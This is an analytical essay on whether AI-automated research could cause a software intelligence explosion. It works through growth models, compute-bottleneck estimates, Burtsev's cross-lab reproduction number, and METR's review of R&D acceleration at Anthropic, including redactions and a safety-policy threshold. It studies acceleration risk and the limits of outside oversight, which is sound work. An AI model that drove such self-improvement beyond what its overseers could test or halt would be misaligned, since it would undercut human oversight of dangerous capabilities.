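*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* starts from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. If A is the efficiency of the software and L is the research effort, we can write the model as

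growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If people do the research and their number grows steadily, software settles into steady growth too, doubling r = λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. If AI does the research on fixed hardware, L grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is larger than β, which means that r is above 1. So progress accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the quality of the software.

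The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months, which matches the imagined lab's fourfold yearly gain from software.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 7 weeks | 3 years |
| 2 | 8 days | 20 months |

Real software would reach some limit before the doublings became arbitrarily short. The first doubling might take much less than six months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after full automation, a lab could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers.

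We can estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Forethought put the doubling time of efficiency at about six months, halfway between estimates for training and for running models. It concluded that r is probably above 1, meaning that software improved faster than research effort grew. But the estimate is sensitive to the inputs. If research effort had doubled every nine months, a six-month doubling time for software would make r 1.5, and a 13-month doubling time would make it 0.7. Counting the growing compute for experiments as research effort also lowers r.

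*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how much better models must help researchers for progress to accelerate without any growth in chips or staff. The estimated threshold is a gain in research productivity of at least 15% for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The paper puts the actual gain at around 9% a point since coding agents appeared, and rising. If the index rises by 14 points a year, as it has for reasoning models, a 9% gain per point would make researchers about 3.3 times as productive each year, while the threshold would require them to become about seven times as productive. In a note, METR (2026), where two of the paper's authors work, calls the calibration very loose and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

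Labs also learn from each other, so a single lab may be the wrong unit to analyze. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek developed a general model in which progress in one research field boosts research in others, and higher economic output also boosts research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies a similar idea to labs. His reproduction number R compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. If R is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Suppose each of two labs turns one unit of improvement into 0.7 units of further improvement of its own and 0.5 at the other lab. Neither lab's gains would grow if it worked alone, but together the labs have an R of 1.2. Copying between labs, which often shortens a leader's advantage, can therefore help start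 an acceleration.

Crossing this threshold, which resembles the one in a nuclear pile, wouldn't look like a jump. In Burtsev's model, amplification starts from zero and increases smoothly, so at first it would be hard to tell from ordinary progress. The time a lab needs to build a successor, τ, also limits the speed. However much research the lab does, the extra gain can't grow at a rate above ln(R)/τ. If R is 1.2 and a cycle lasts nine months, the gain takes at least 34 months to double. With a one-month cycle, it takes at least about four.

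### Would a shortage of compute stop the loop?

Researchers can't work out in advance which machine learning ideas will succeed, so they have to run experiments, which require chips. As ideas get harder to find, researchers need more experiments. A lab with millions of automated researchers and a fixed number of chips might therefore soon run out of ways to use the researchers.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a version of this objection that uses a standard economic formula:

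speed of progress = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 today. The parameter ρ describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, extra labour alone can speed up progress only to a limit. The table gives the speed relative to today's.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
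| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Economists' estimates of how easily labour can substitute for capital in other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, where lower values mean substitution is harder. Epoch AI used an estimate of about −0.4 from American manufacturing to argue that a software-driven acceleration would soon die out. A researcher at Forethought thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every researcher at a lab to the level of its best would make progress six times as fast.

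The most important reply is that labs need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. But they still can't run more experiments close to frontier size. Forethought answers that labs may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. It adds that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving.

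That last point is weaker than it looks, because part of the improvement came from the growth of the Transformer's lead, which would stop on fixed hardware. Extrapolation from small runs is a better reply, though researchers would still have to check for problems that appear only near full size, as with Muon.

Training time is the other obstacle. With a method that makes training ten times as efficient, the lab can spend 9 days instead of 90 training a model as good as the one it had planned. It gives up the better model that 90 days with the new method would have produced, but it can start the next cycle much sooner.

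A Forethought researcher tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone will raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks. That would equal almost four years of progress at the hypothetical lab's usual pace.

### Scale-dependent methods cut both ways

A software feedback loop has to work without bigger training runs, so past progress that depended on bigger runs is a poor guide to it. Forethought reports a projection from Gundlach's team that better methods gave a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 with the amount of compute that labs actually used, but only a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is a doubling about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer, which would be hard to repeat.

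But if many methods only become useful above a certain scale, past discoveries are also weaker evidence of what remains to be found at larger scales. Forethought suggests that AI systems that started doing research after training runs had reached 10³² FLOP might find many algorithms that work at that scale but are useless at 10²⁷. Human researchers would have had little time to explore that range, and few would have had the chips to do so. Automated researchers could then make many overdue discoveries within months, and each would provide its full gain as soon as it was found.

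### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on whether this loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data while preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

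METR's best guess is that Anthropic has improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

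The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speedup, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also has few hard questions left. Since it mostly measures tasks with clear answers, progress on messier work may have sped up less.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers told METR about early signs that it might soon be able to.

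Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, calculated how much AI must be helping researchers. She assumed that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, as in the last row of the compute table, so software progress speeds up by the square root of the increase in labour. Doubling the pace of overall progress would take four to nine times as much labour. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase must keep growing to hold the new pace, and Cotra guesses that the increase needed is now about tenfold. In the worked case, tenfold labour would raise the yearly software gain from 4-fold to about 80-fold, the gain needed to double the lab's overall pace.

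Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12-fold. In March, the median answer in a poll of 130 research staff was about fourfold. People tend to overestimate such gains, and Anthropic thought the March figure was somewhat high. Still, some forecasters had expected much less. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

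Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding may be the most important claim in METR's assessment, and it is one of the hardest for outsiders to judge.

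The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public account had been more reassuring than its private one. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below a factor of two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

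That threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI was contributing much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its share-sale filing in early November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quotes this line, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

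The pace can double even if the loop isn't self-sustaining. In Burtsev's model, progress can be fast when R is below 1 and can look ordinary when R is slightly above 1. To tell whether the loop is self-sustaining, a lab would have to measure how much each model speeds up work on the next, across several generations.

### More insights or bigger steps?

Faster research should usually make progress smoother. If a lab finds n independent improvements of similar size in a year, random variation in the year's total is about 1/√n of the total, which is 50% for four improvements and 16% for forty. Each improvement is also worth fewer months of progress when the trend is faster, as when the tenfold method fell from 9 months of progress to 4.6. A lab that can test many more ideas at several sizes would also catch most scale-dependent methods while their advantage is still small.

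AI also seems to help most with incremental work. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If AI speeds up this work first, rare large insights will account for a smaller share of total progress.

Averaging over many insights smooths progress much less if a few of them provide most of the gain. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for more than 70% of the 3,360-fold improvement that Gundlach's team estimated. AI researchers good enough to find such ideas might find several in a year, until none were left.

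Automation also removes some of the delays that spread a large gain over time. With a nine-month ladder, the imagined lab had a reason to release a rough version of its method in May and the full version in October. If the ladder took three weeks, the lab would probably wait for the full version, and users would get the whole gain at once. AI agents could also rewrite a lab's code for unfamiliar chips and reassign experiments overnight, so the lab could use more of its chips for one training run than it can now.

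Rivals would also have less time to respond. If progress sped up tenfold and a rival still needed four months to copy a method, the leader would make as much progress in that time as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace. A rival with equally good AI systems doing its research might copy the method in two weeks, but the leader might keep its best systems for itself.

### A step or a steep slope?

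Fast enough progress can look like a jump to outsiders even if no single advance is large. Suppose AI makes the imagined lab's software progress ten times as fast, and the lab releases a model every two months. Its software then improves about tenfold between releases, as much as the tenfold method would have provided. Customers see a large jump at each release, even though the lab's staff saw it build up through dozens of modest improvements.

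Data on intermediate models can show whether an apparent jump was a single step or a period of fast, continuous progress. If progress was continuous, the jump divides into smaller increments as we add more models, while a true step stays the same size. Mowshowitz gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which could look like a one-time step with the usual pace on either side if we consider only the company's public models. With its internal models included, the data show a faster trend.

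The difference between a steep slope and a true step matters most inside the lab. On a steep slope, the lab can test intermediate models and stop if one behaves badly. With a true step, the first model that shows the new ability already has all of it. For a government that needs six months to write a safety test, the two are almost equally bad. Forethought's case for a software intelligence explosion assumes no discontinuity, yet dangerous abilities could still appear before anyone outside the lab is ready for them.
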